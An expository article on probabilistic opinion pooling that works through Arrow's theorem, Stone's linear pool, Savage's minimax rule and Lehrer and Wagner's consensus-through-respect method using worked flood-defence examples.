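# Probabilistic opinion pooling: Stone's and Lehrer and Wagner's methods, and how they compare with preference aggregation

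## Rankings, probabilities and Arrow's theorem

Probabilistic opinion pooling combines several people's probability judgements into one judgement that can stand for the group. Preference aggregation, which is older, combines several people's rankings of some options into a group ranking. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild. Some later writers have proposed pooling as a way around this result. Whether they are right depends on how similar the two problems are.

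A single committee may have to combine both rankings and probabilities. Suppose a coastal town asks three experts what to do about flooding. They must rank three options: building a sea wall (a), moving the lowest-lying houses uphill (b) and waiting (c). They must also estimate the probability that the world will warm by over one degree Celsius within two decades. Suppose their estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the figures Dietrich and List (2014) use for the same question in their example of three climate experts in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*.

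### Opinions, utilities and preference orderings

The formal theory of pooling starts from a set of possible worlds, each of which settles every matter under discussion. An event is the set of worlds in which it happens. In another climate example from Dietrich and List, a world settles three yes-or-no matters: whether greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold, whether concentrations above the threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. One of the eight combinations of answers is contradictory (concentrations exceed the threshold, exceeding it causes ice-free summers, but summers are not ice-free), which leaves seven worlds. Any set of worlds counts as an event, so the seven worlds give 2^7 = 128 events.

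A probability assignment gives every event a number from 0 to 1 and obeys two rules. The event that contains all the worlds gets probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of an event is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in it, so a person who has fixed the probabilities of the seven worlds has fixed those of all 128 events. In this literature, an "opinion" is one person's probability assignment.

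A person's opinion does not show what they want, so the theory uses utilities, numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome. Suppose the mayor gives the sea wall a utility of 60 if the warming comes and 70 if it does not, and gives waiting 20 and 100 in the same two cases. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. If the mayor takes the chance of warming to be 0.3, the wall has an expected utility of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67, and waiting has 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76, so she should wait. At 0.5 the figures are 65 and 60, so she should build. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance is 3/7, or about 0.43. A deputy with the same utilities as the mayor could still rank the options the other way round because he disagreed with her about the chance of warming.

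A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, with ties allowed. It must cover every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that anyone who likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, must like a at least as much as c. Suppose one person's utilities for a, b and c are 100, 90 and 0, and another's are 100, 10 and 0. Both have the ordering abc, although b is nearly as good as a for the first person and nearly as bad as c for the second. A preference ordering contains only information about order, called ordinal information, and omits the sizes of the gaps between options, which are cardinal information.

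### The Condorcet cycle

Suppose the three experts rank the town's options a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. The obvious way to get a group ranking is to vote on the options two at a time.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | experts 1 and 3 | expert 2 | a |
| b against c | experts 1 and 2 | expert 3 | b |
| c against a | experts 2 and 3 | expert 1 | c |

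So the group prefers the wall to moving the houses, moving the houses to waiting, and waiting to the wall. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each expert's ranking is consistent, a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Because of the cycle, the outcome can depend on the order of the votes even when the experts' preferences stay the same. If the chair first pits the wall against moving the houses, and then the winner against waiting, the town waits. If she starts with moving the houses against waiting, and then pits the winner against the wall, the town gets its wall.

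Condorcet's contemporaries and successors looked for a better method than majority voting by proposing particular methods and studying how they behaved. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a good method ought to have and asked which methods have them.

### Arrow's five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their now standard form. Unrestricted domain requires the method to work for every combination of rankings that people might hold. With ties allowed, three options can be ranked in 13 ways, so for three people the method must handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Collective ordering requires the result always to be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. Weak Pareto, a unanimity condition, requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too. Non-dictatorship excludes any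 method that has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose the experts change their rankings from abc, bca and cab to bac, cab and bca. Option b has moved in all three lists, but expert 1 still prefers a to c and the other two still prefer c to a, so the group's ranking of a and c must stay the same.

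According to Arrow's theorem, no method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that there must be at least two people. The problem does not arise with only two options, because a single majority vote cannot produce a cycle.

Pairwise majority voting meets four of the conditions but fails on collective ordering, as the town found out. Always copying expert 1's ranking meets every condition except non-dictatorship. The Borda count, which gives points for places in each person's list, always delivers a ranking but violates independence. Suppose a flood-warning system is added as option d, and the experts rank the options abcd, bacd and bacd. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, a scores 10 and b scores 11. If expert 1 then moves b to the bottom of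 his list, making it acdb, b's score drops to 9 and a wins, though nobody has changed their mind about a against b. The example also shows why people care about independence, since an expert who favours the wall can get it by falsely ranking his second choice last.

Most ways of living with the theorem drop one of its conditions or change what people submit. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people always gives an ordering if everybody arranges the options along the same line, say by cost, and likes each option less the further it lies from their own favourite. This gives up unrestricted domain, which may be reasonable for some decisions and unrealistic for others.

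Changing the inputs is the route that matters for pooling. Arrow deliberately allowed only rankings as inputs. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to the utility of another. He thought that even if strength of preference is real and measurable within one person, there is no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

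Later work partly supports him. Amartya Sen rebuilt the framework so that people could submit utilities instead of rankings, and found that cardinal information alone does not remove the impossibility. The utilities must also be comparable between people. Otherwise, someone who multiplies all her utilities by ten describes the same preferences but counts for ten times as much in a sum of everyone's utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grades such as "good" and "poor" work better than rankings, because ordering the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions that take grades as inputs. But if people may have very different standards for awarding the same grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

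### Pooling the experts' probabilities

The temperature question looks much easier. A pooling function is a rule that takes the list of individual opinions and returns one collective opinion. The simplest one averages the experts' probabilities, which gives (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. The panel could also weight its members unequally. If expert 1 gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, the collective probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both calculations are cases of linear pooling, a weighted arithmetic average whose weights are fixed and non-negative and sum to one. Other pooling functions exist, including some that multiply probabilities, but only the linear ones satisfy a certain pair of plausible axioms, except in the smallest cases.

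An average of this kind cannot produce anything like the Condorcet cycle, because averaging three coherent opinions always gives a coherent opinion. Each expert's probabilities for "warming" and "no warming" sum to one, so the averages do too. More generally, if events exclude one another, the average probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their average probabilities, because the average of a set of sums is the sum of the averages.

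That contrast appeals to anyone looking for a way round Arrow's theorem. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training AI models to give the answers that people's judgements favour, presents probabilistic opinions as a way to avoid the theorem, and cites the statistician Mervyn Stone and the joint work of Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. The argument has some merit, since probabilities have sizes as well as an order, and everybody states them on the same scale from 0 to 1. But probabilities express beliefs rather than preferences, as when someone thinks a flood likely without wanting one, so it remains open whether pooling solves Arrow's problem or a different one.

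### What the pooled number is for

People pool opinions for different reasons. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) describe three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. A policymaker may want a summary of their views. Somebody else may want to score the group's forecasts over the years. One of the three may want to revise her own opinion after hearing the others, or all three may sit on a board that has to act. Elkin and Pettigrew think that no single rule serves all of these purposes equally well.

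Dietrich and List distinguish two ways to treat a pooled opinion, as a compromise or as a consensus. If the experts' 0.5 is a compromise, each of them keeps a private opinion and uses 0.5 only when speaking or acting for the panel. Expert 1 can sign the report to the mayor and go on betting his own money at 0.3. If it is a consensus, he has to come to believe 0.5 himself. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but requiring consensus is much harder to defend. A panel that must give the mayor a single number has an obvious reason to settle on one, but expert 1 needs a reason to think that his own number was wrong. Elkin and Pettigrew note that philosophers often regard pooled opinions as compromises in this sense.

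The grounds for choosing a pooling function also vary. On an epistemic view, the collective opinion should reflect the evidence or track the truth, while on a procedural view it should represent the members fairly. When some members are more competent than others, an epistemic approach lets the better judges dominate, but a procedural one may require equal weights.

The choice of weights can determine whether the town builds a sea wall. With equal weights, the panel reports a probability of 0.5, which is above the mayor's threshold of 0.43, so she builds. If the panel instead gives expert 1 a weight of 0.6 because he has by far the best record, it reports 0.42. Waiting then has an expected utility of 66.4, against 65.8 for building, so the mayor waits, even though the experts' opinions and her utilities are unchanged.

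## Stone's opinion pool: averaged probabilities and a shared utility

The mayor in the flood example asked the experts for probabilities and supplied the utilities herself, so the experts never had to agree on how bad a flood would be. In 1961 Mervyn Stone considered a group with no mayor, whose members have to make a decision together. He assumed they agree on the utility of every option in every circumstance and disagree only about how probable the circumstances are.

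Stone's solution, which he called the Opinion Pool, has three steps. The group first gives each member a weight. It then uses those weights to take a linear average of the members' probabilities. Finally, it decides as a single person would, by choosing the option with the highest expected utility under the pooled opinion.

Stone stated the rule for quantities that can vary continuously, such as the height of next winter's highest tide. An opinion about the tide is then a density, a curve with a total area of 1 beneath it. The area beneath any stretch of the curve is the probability that the tide falls in that range. If k members have densities p1(θ), ..., pk(θ), where θ is the unknown height, and weights λ1, ..., λk, the pooled density is

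λ1 p1(θ) + λ2 p2(θ) + ... + λk pk(θ).

For a yes-or-no question, the same formula averages plain probabilities. Suppose a council of eleven is deciding whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier costs 25, and a flood without it costs 100, so building is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 0.25. Ten members put that probability at 0.1 and one puts it at 0.7. With equal weights, the pooled probability is (10 × 0.1 + 0.7) / 11, or about 0.155. The expected cost of going without the barrier is therefore about 15.5, compared with 25 for building it, so the council does not build.

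The council could reach the same answer by averaging the members' expected losses instead of their probabilities. Ten members expect to lose 10 without the barrier and one expects to lose 70, which also averages to about 15.5. The two methods always agree, because an option's expected utility under the averaged probabilities equals the average of the members' own expected utilities.

### The shared utility

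The calculation treats a flood as four times as bad as paying for the barrier, and all eleven members must accept that figure. If one of the ten owned a house on the seafront and put the cost of a flood at 500, she would want the barrier even at a flood probability of 0.1, and the group would have no common cost to multiply by the pooled probability. Stone avoids this problem by assuming that all members share the same utility function. Weerahandi and Zidek (1981), in *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, point out that his pool does not provide a theory of group decision when the members' utilities differ.

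The assumption of a shared utility suits some groups better than others. *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* distinguishes between people who rank actions differently because their objectives differ and people who do so only because they disagree about what will happen. It places disinterested consultants in the second group. Whether experts share a utility matters even less when they only advise. In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a single decision maker who knows little about a quantity consults several experts and combines their distributions into one for her own analysis. Only her utilities are involved, as with the mayor. That reason for ignoring differences in values doesn't apply to a council whose members must live with the result.

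### Savage's group minimax rule

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) had already posed the problem of a group with one utility function and several opinions. He gives the jury as the standard case. In legal theory, jurors take their values from the law but may still disagree about the facts.

Savage's own proposal, the group minimax rule, uses what he called losses and later writers often call regrets. A member's regret for an option is how much lower she judges its expected utility to be than that of the option she thinks best. The group finds the largest regret any member has for each option, then chooses the option for which that regret is smallest.

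| Decision | Regret of each of the ten members at 0.1 | Regret of the member at 0.7 | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 25 − 10 = 15 | 0 | 15 | 13.6 |
| Do not build | 0 | 70 − 25 = 45 | 45 | 4.1 |

Under Savage's rule, the council builds even though ten of its eleven members oppose it. It would still build if a thousand members held the opinion 0.1, because adding them doesn't change the largest regrets. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason, and Stone repeated the complaint when he proposed the pool as an alternative. In Stone's rule with equal weights, the number of members who hold each opinion does affect the decision. If only two members were at 0.1 and one at 0.7, the pooled probability would be 0.3 and the council would build, but with four at 0.1 it would be 0.22 and the council would not build.

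Savage also came very close to Stone's rule. He suggested that a group that wanted to be democratic might minimise the average regret instead of the largest. A member's regret for an option is the expected utility of her favourite option minus that of the option itself. Her favourite's expected utility is the same whichever option the group considers, so the option with the lowest average regret has the highest average expected utility, and is therefore the one the equal-weight pool selects.

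He still saw a use for the minimax rule when nobody knows how many people hold each opinion, as when a scientist publishes a result for all the specialists in a field. She can only try to recommend something that nobody with a reasonable opinion will think a serious mistake, and for that purpose an opinion with one supporter matters as much as an opinion with fifty. But somebody then has to decide which opinions are reasonable, since a single unreasonable one can determine the result.

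The table assumes that the council must either build or not build. Savage also allowed groups to leave the choice to chance. For example, two walkers who disagree about which branch of a fork leads home might toss a coin. If the council builds with probability 0.75, the ten have a regret of 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 and the lone member has a regret of 0.25 × 45 = 11.25, so the largest regret falls from 15 to 11.25. Under Stone's rule a lottery never helps, because its expected utility is an average of its options' expected utilities and so cannot be higher than the best option's.

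Savage worried that members might lie about their opinions to steer the decision. Suppose the lone member's honest estimate is 0.35. Her regret at not building is then 10, less than the others' regret of 15 at building, so the council does not build. If she claims 0.7, the council builds the barrier, however many people disagree with her. Members can manipulate a pool too, but only in proportion to their weight. In the council of eleven, even if she claimed to be certain of a flood, the pooled probability would reach only 0.18, too low for the council to build. In a council of five, with the other four at 0.1, claiming 0.9 would be enough.

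Sometimes the two rules agree, and a group can accept a plan even though its members will never agree on the facts. In one of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They must place one joint bet on which side won, and may first examine a random sample of 1,001 ballots. No sample will change either man's mind. But before seeing the sample, both can accept a plan to bet on whichever side has the majority in it, because each thinks the chance that it will mislead them is only about 0.0008. The minimax rule and the equal-weight pool both select this plan. The pool does so because both men are almost certain the plan will win, whereas for a fixed bet on either side, one man is certain it will win and the other is certain it will lose. But once they have seen the ballots, one of them will wish he could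 back out. Savage considered this a serious objection to his rule, and it applies equally to the pool.

Elkin gives another argument against averaging in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, proposing that a group should never buy or sell bets at prices that its members regret. Elkin argues that linear pooling fails this requirement and that a rival method, "opinion agglomeration", meets it. At a pooled probability of 0.155, the council would regard 15.5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if there is a flood. Ten members would regret buying at that price because they think the ticket is worth only 10, and the lone member would regret selling because they think it is worth 70. If the council can refuse to trade, it can avoid both regrets by not trading at prices between 10 and 70. The requirement is less helpful for the barrier, because not building is also a decision, and one of the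 members regrets it.

### Stone's test of the pooled decision

To judge how good the pooled decision is, Stone supposed that the circumstances have an actual probability distribution, which the group does not know. A group that uses the pool acts as if it knew this distribution to be the average of its members' opinions. Stone asked when the pooled decision would be at least as good, by the actual distribution, as the worst of the decisions that the members would have made alone. In symbols, the condition is

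u[dλ | pa] ≥ min over i of u[di | pa],

where pa is the actual distribution, dλ is the pooled decision, di is the decision that member i would make alone, and u[d | p] is the expected utility of decision d under distribution p.

This requirement is weak. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.5. Not building the barrier then has an expected cost of 50, twice the barrier's price. The pooled decision not to build still meets the requirement, because ten members would have made the same mistake by themselves. A pool cannot fail when there are only two options. If all the members favour the same option, the pool selects it too (or ties it with the other). If they are split, some of them favour the worse option, so the pooled decision cannot be worse than theirs. A pool can fail only if there are at least three options and it selects one that no member would have chosen.

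That can happen when a compromise option carries a risk everybody has overlooked. Suppose a harbour master and a river warden must choose between a sea wall, a river embankment and a dam across the estuary. The dam works fairly well against either kind of flood but would be disastrous in an earthquake. The harbour master's probabilities for a sea flood, a river flood and an earthquake are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the warden's are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The actual probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

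| Option | Utility in a sea flood | Utility in a river flood | Utility in an earthquake | Expected utility: harbour master | Expected utility: warden | Expected utility: equal pool | Expected utility: actual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Embankment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Dam | 6 | 6 | −100 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −15.2 |

The pool gives each flood a probability of 0.5 and the earthquake 0, so the two people build the dam. Under the actual distribution, the dam has an expected utility of −15.2, whereas either person acting alone would have achieved 4. Savage's rule would also have chosen the dam, because it causes each of them a regret of only 3. The sea wall and the embankment each cause one of them a regret of 8, and tossing a coin between those two would leave both with a regret of 4.

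The failure depends on both of them having ruled out the earthquake. If each had given it a probability of 0.01, taken equally from the probabilities of the two floods, the dam's pooled expected utility would have been 4.94, just below the 4.95 of the other two options, and they would not have built it. Averaging cannot add a possibility that no member has thought of, but it keeps any possibility to which a member with a positive weight gives some probability.

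### Conditions that guarantee a pass

Stone proved two theorems, each giving conditions under which the pooled decision must pass. The first covers groups of two and restricts the actual distribution or, equivalently, the two opinions. The second restricts the available decisions and the utility function.

For two members, it is enough that the actual distribution is a weighted average of their opinions. The pooled opinion lies on the straight line from the warden's opinion to the harbour master's, and each option's expected utility changes at a constant rate along that line. At the warden's end, his favourite has at least as high an expected utility as the pooled decision. At the pooled opinion, the pooled decision has at least as high an expected utility as the warden's favourite, and because the rates are constant, this remains true all the way to the harbour master's end. So if the actual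 distribution lies between the pooled opinion and the harbour master's, the pooled decision is at least as good as the warden's. If it lies between the warden's opinion and the pooled opinion, the same argument from the other end shows that the pooled decision is at least as good as the harbour master's.

In the dam example, the actual distribution is not on the line, because every point on the line gives the earthquake a probability of zero. The guarantee does not extend to three members, even when the actual distribution is an average of their opinions, because their opinions and the actual distribution need not all lie on one line.

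Restricting the decisions and utilities can guarantee that the pool's choice is never worse than every member's choice, whatever the truth is. Suppose the council has to choose the height of a barrier, and its loss is the square of the difference between that height and the highest tide. Each member's best choice is then the average tide that he or she expects, and the pool selects the weighted average of those choices. If one member expects 2 metres and another expects 4, an equal-weight pool selects 3. The expected loss grows with the distance between the chosen height and the true average tide. Because 3 lies between 2 and 4, at least one of those heights is at least as far from the true average as 3 is, even if the true average is 10 metres. The same argument works for any number of members. It doesn't work in the dam example because the options have no such ordering. The dam is a compromise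 between the other options in a flood but much worse than either in an earthquake.

Passing the test does not make 3 metres an attractive choice. Weerahandi and Zidek object that an averaged density typically has several peaks and so may fail to identify a typical value. If both members are confident, their averaged density has one peak near 2 metres, another near 4 and very little between them, so by choosing 3 metres the council would be building for a tide that neither member expects. With squared losses, 3 metres is still a sensible hedge. If the council gained something only when the barrier almost exactly matched the tide, a height at one of the peaks would have higher expected utility under the pool.

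### Where the weights come from

Stone observed that setting every weight to 1/k makes the pool democratic, but he offered no method for finding the weights when some members know more than others. He also did not derive the averaging from axioms; Michael Bacharach and Albert Madansky later did. The council would build if the lone member's weight were more than a quarter, since the pooled probability is 0.1 plus 0.6 times her weight.

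*Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, a 1991 paper, derives weights for a more specific problem, in which the members start from the same opinion and share a loss function, but reach different opinions because they have seen different data. If their data sets are independent given the true value of the unknown quantity, the paper gives the best way to pool the opinions. If not, it gives the best weights for a linear pool in certain problems. To use these results, a group needs to know how its members' evidence is related, but Stone's problem gives only their opinions.

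## Lehrer and Wagner: consensus from mutual respect

Stone's pool requires a set of weights, which Stone left the group to find. The American philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that the members could find them by judging one another. He worked out a first version of this theory in 1973 and developed it in several articles. He then worked with the mathematician Carl Wagner, who solved some of its formal problems and extended it. Lehrer and Wagner set out the full theory in 1981 in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* and applied it to politics, ethics, science and language.

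Lehrer and Wagner thought the members ought to adopt the pooled opinion as their own. They therefore sought a consensus in Dietrich and List's demanding sense, as well as weights for Stone's method. Lehrer titled a 1976 article *When Rational Disagreement Is Impossible*.

### The argument from respect

Suppose a town asks three engineers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, how probable it is that a storm will overtop the old sea wall within ten years. Ada thinks 0.2, Ben 0.5 and Cleo 0.8, and they still disagree after sharing their data and arguing about it. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, start from the opinions that people still hold "after thorough discussion".

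Each engineer now divides one unit of respect among all three, herself included. In the version Martini (2011) describes in *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*, members first mark one another on a scale from 0 to 1, then divide each mark by the total they gave. If Ada gives herself 1, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 0.4, her marks add up to 2 and her respect weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Halving every mark would give her the same weights, so a member who thinks the whole panel excellent can end up with the same weights as one who thinks it mediocre.

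| | Weight for Ada | Weight for Ben | Weight for Cleo | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Now suppose Ada stands by these weights but refuses to move from 0.2. Both of her colleagues assign higher probabilities, so a weighted average can equal 0.2 only if it gives Ada all the weight. She claims to respect her colleagues, but she is behaving as if their opinions were worthless. Lehrer and Wagner argue in their 1981 book that a member who won't average is in effect averaging with "a weight of zero" for all her colleagues (quoted in Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan 2012, *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*). Lehrer concluded that experts who go on disagreeing must be dogmatic, have failed to exchange all their information, or have missed the mathematical consequences of their own position.

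The argument allows Ben to keep his opinion of 0.5 while respecting Ada and Cleo, but not to keep it regardless of what they think. He gives each of them a weight of 0.2, and their opinions lie equally far from his on opposite sides, so the average is still 0.5. Had Cleo's opinion been 0.9, he would have had to move to 0.52.

The argument also assumes that respecting an opinion means averaging it with one's own. Several critics reject this step, and Lehrer and Wagner support it separately with a theorem about axioms. Martini and colleagues explain its appeal by comparing Ada's position to Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting something and adding that one doesn't believe it. Ada is in effect saying that the probability is 0.2, but that people she trusts on such questions put it higher. She could remove the tension by trusting them less or by changing her estimate. Lehrer and Wagner's method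 always changes the estimate. Martini and colleagues point out that if everybody withdrew their trust instead, the group would never reach a decision.

### From one round to many

Ada's new opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. Ben's stays at 0.50 and Cleo's falls to 0.65. Their opinions are now closer together, but Ada still gives positive weight to two people whose opinions are higher than hers. If the argument for averaging was good the first time, it applies again, so they average the new opinions.

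| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Gap between Ada and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.551 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0 |

Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, explains how a second revision could draw on new information instead of reusing the old. Suppose Ben knows Cleo's record well and Ada doesn't. When Ada sees Ben move towards Cleo, she learns that someone she trusts thinks highly of Cleo, and that gives her a reason to move further towards Cleo too. One round might therefore not be enough, though Bradley doubts that repeated averaging is the right way to respond to such information.

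Let W be the matrix of respect weights, with one row for each member, and p the column of opinions. The opinions are Wp after one round of averaging, W(Wp) = W²p after two, and Wᵏp after k. Each row of W² gives the weights of the original opinions in one member's opinion after two rounds. Ada's row is (0.33, 0.39, 0.28), so her opinion is 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.485, as in the table. Ben's original opinion now has more weight in Ada's opinion than her own original opinion does, because some of it has also reached her through Cleo.

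As k grows, the rows of Wᵏ converge to the same row, which contains the consensual weights. In the limit, the engineers agree about the sea wall and about how much each of their original opinions should count. Lehrer and Wagner describe the consensual weights as the product of "iterated mutual evaluation" and as the group's collective judgement of each member's expertise.

The engineers don't have to carry out the rounds. Anyone who had the nine respect weights could calculate the consensual weights before hearing any opinions about the wall, and then use them in Stone's pool. The rounds are supposed to justify the result by showing each engineer that her own weights already commit her to 0.529.

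### Power and respect

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the same mathematics in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In his model, each member of a group has a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's distributions. DeGroot worked out which distribution the group ends up agreeing on. The model also works if each member states a single best estimate instead of a distribution.

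People who study social networks now use DeGroot's model to describe how opinions spread. In that use, the weight of 0.3 that Ada gives Ben measures how much Ben actually influences her, whether or not he deserves to. Lehrer and Wagner use the same equations to work out how far she ought to change her opinion. According to Martini and colleagues, DeGroot also meant his model to be normative, but he concentrated on its mathematical properties and left the philosophical defence to Lehrer and Wagner.

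In 1956 John French proposed a related but plainly descriptive model, in which a "power matrix" records how strongly each person can influence each of the others. Wagner (1978), in *Consensus through respect*, notes that people in French's model may not know how much power others have over them, or may know and resent it. Lehrer's experts give weight to one another freely and knowingly, and only because they respect one another's expertise. A junior engineer who fears her boss and one who admires him might both give him a weight of 0.9. The calculation would be the same, but Lehrer and Wagner can claim a rational consensus only in the second case.

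### When opinions converge

The gap between Ada and Cleo shrinks to 40% of its previous size in every round because of the weights the engineers assign. All three give Ada at least 0.1, Ben at least 0.3 and Cleo at least 0.2. These minimum weights add up to 0.6, so 0.6 of each new opinion is the same for everyone, and the new opinions can differ only in the remaining 0.4. The widest gap in the group therefore shrinks to at most 40% of its previous size. The same reasoning applies to any group in which everyone gives everyone some weight, though smaller weights make the process slower.

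A group will reach consensus if everyone gives everyone positive weight, but this isn't necessary, because people can also influence each other indirectly. Lecture notes on opinion dynamics from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example of three people with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/4, 3/4). The second person gives the third no weight, but she gives weight to the first, who gives weight to the third, so after two rounds one sixth of her opinion comes from the third person's original one. By then everyone's opinion includes some of everyone else's. Every two rounds reduce the widest gap between their opinions to less than 40% of its size, and the consensus gives their original opinions weights of 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11.

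Lehrer and Wagner call a link of this kind a chain of respect. Martini quotes their sufficient condition for consensus. If there is a chain of positive respect from each member to every other member, and at least one member gives some weight to himself, then the group converges and every member has a positive consensual weight.

The requirement about self-respect excludes a case in which opinions never settle. If two people each give all their weight to the other, they swap opinions in every round. Starting from 0.2 and 0.8, they go to 0.8 and 0.2, then back again. If one of them keeps even a little weight for herself, their opinions converge.

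Bradley gives a weaker condition that guarantees consensus but not positive weights. Some member must respect himself, and a chain of respect must lead to him from everyone else, but he need not respect anyone in return. If Ben gave himself a weight of 1, and Ada and Cleo kept the weights in the table, all three would end up at Ben's 0.5.

The method fails to produce a consensus when a group splits into camps that give each other no weight. Martini has an example with four people, who might be two hydrologists and two builders. The hydrologists assign weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) within their camp, and the builders assign (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) within theirs. Each pair lists the weight on the camp's first member, then the second. Repeated averaging converges to weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the hydrologists and about 0.14 and 0.86 for the builders. If the hydrologists start at 0.2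 and 0.3, they agree on 0.26. If the builders start at 0.6 and 0.95, they agree on 0.90, and further rounds bring the camps no closer. The argument from respect gives them no reason to move either, since their refusal is consistent with the zero weight each camp gives the other.

A very small change in the weights can make a large difference to the result. Suppose the first hydrologist moves 0.01 of the weight she gives herself to the first builder. There is now a chain of respect from both hydrologists to the builders, but none in the other direction, so the hydrologists converge to 0.90 and the builders never move. If the first builder also moves 0.01 of his self-weight to the first hydrologist, all four converge on about 0.73. They would reach the same value if both had moved only 0.001, because the size of equal transfers affects only the speed of convergence. Even with transfers of 0.01,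 the four would need several hundred rounds to come within 0.01 of one another.

Kelly (2006) summarises Lehrer's claim as leaving no room for rational disagreement among people who share the same information and have even minimal respect for each other. The mathematics bears this out literally in the hydrologists' case. If they give the other side's opinion a weight of 1% and receive no weight in return, the method commits them to giving up their own opinion entirely.

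### Calculating the consensual weights

There is a quicker way to find the consensual weights than multiplying W by itself many times. Write them as a row π = (π₁, π₂, π₃) for Ada, Ben and Cleo, and look for weights that satisfy

πW = π.

Before a round, the average of the opinions with these weights is πp. After the round it is π(Wp), which equals (πW)p and therefore πp. Rounds don't change this average, though they may change each engineer's opinion. In the end all three hold the same opinion, and any weighted average of three equal numbers is that number, so the consensus must be πp.

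For the three engineers, πW = π stands for three equations, one for each column of the table:

π₁ = 0.5π₁ + 0.2π₂ + 0.1π₃

π₂ = 0.3π₁ + 0.6π₂ + 0.3π₃

π₃ = 0.2π₁ + 0.2π₂ + 0.6π₃

The weights must also sum to one. Ada and Cleo both give Ben 0.3, and their own weights add up to 1 − π₂, so the second equation becomes π₂ = 0.3(1 − π₂) + 0.6π₂, which gives π₂ = 3/7. In the same way the third becomes π₃ = 0.2(1 − π₃) + 0.6π₃, so π₃ = 1/3. That leaves 5/21 for Ada. With a common denominator, the weights are 5/21, 9/21 and 7/21, and the consensus is

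(5 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.8) / 21 = 11.1 / 21 ≈ 0.529.

The plain average of the three opinions is 0.5. The consensus is higher because Cleo's weight is larger than Ada's.

The equations also show that a member's consensual weight is the sum of the respect the member receives, weighted by the consensual weight of each person who gives it, so respect from a well-respected colleague counts for more than respect from somebody whom the others ignore.

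The method gives members equal consensual weights, and so produces the plain average, whenever the weights that each member receives, including her own, add up to one. This can happen even if members don't respect everyone equally, as when three people each give themselves 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Ada, Ben and Cleo don't meet the condition, because Ada receives 0.8 in total, Ben 1.2 and Cleo 1. Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009), in *Consensual Decision-Making Among Epistemic Peers*, use Lehrer and Wagner's method to define when people treat one another as epistemic peers, or equals as judges of a question, and prove a theorem in favour of giving peers equal weight.

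The weight that members give themselves strongly affects the consensus. Suppose Ada raises hers from 0.5 to 0.9 and splits the rest between Ben and Cleo in the same proportion as before, 0.06 and 0.04, while the others keep their weights unchanged. The consensual weights become 25/41, 9/41 and 7/41, and the consensus falls from 0.529 to 0.368. Ada's consensual weight relative to the others rises fivefold because she now gives them a fifth as much weight as before.

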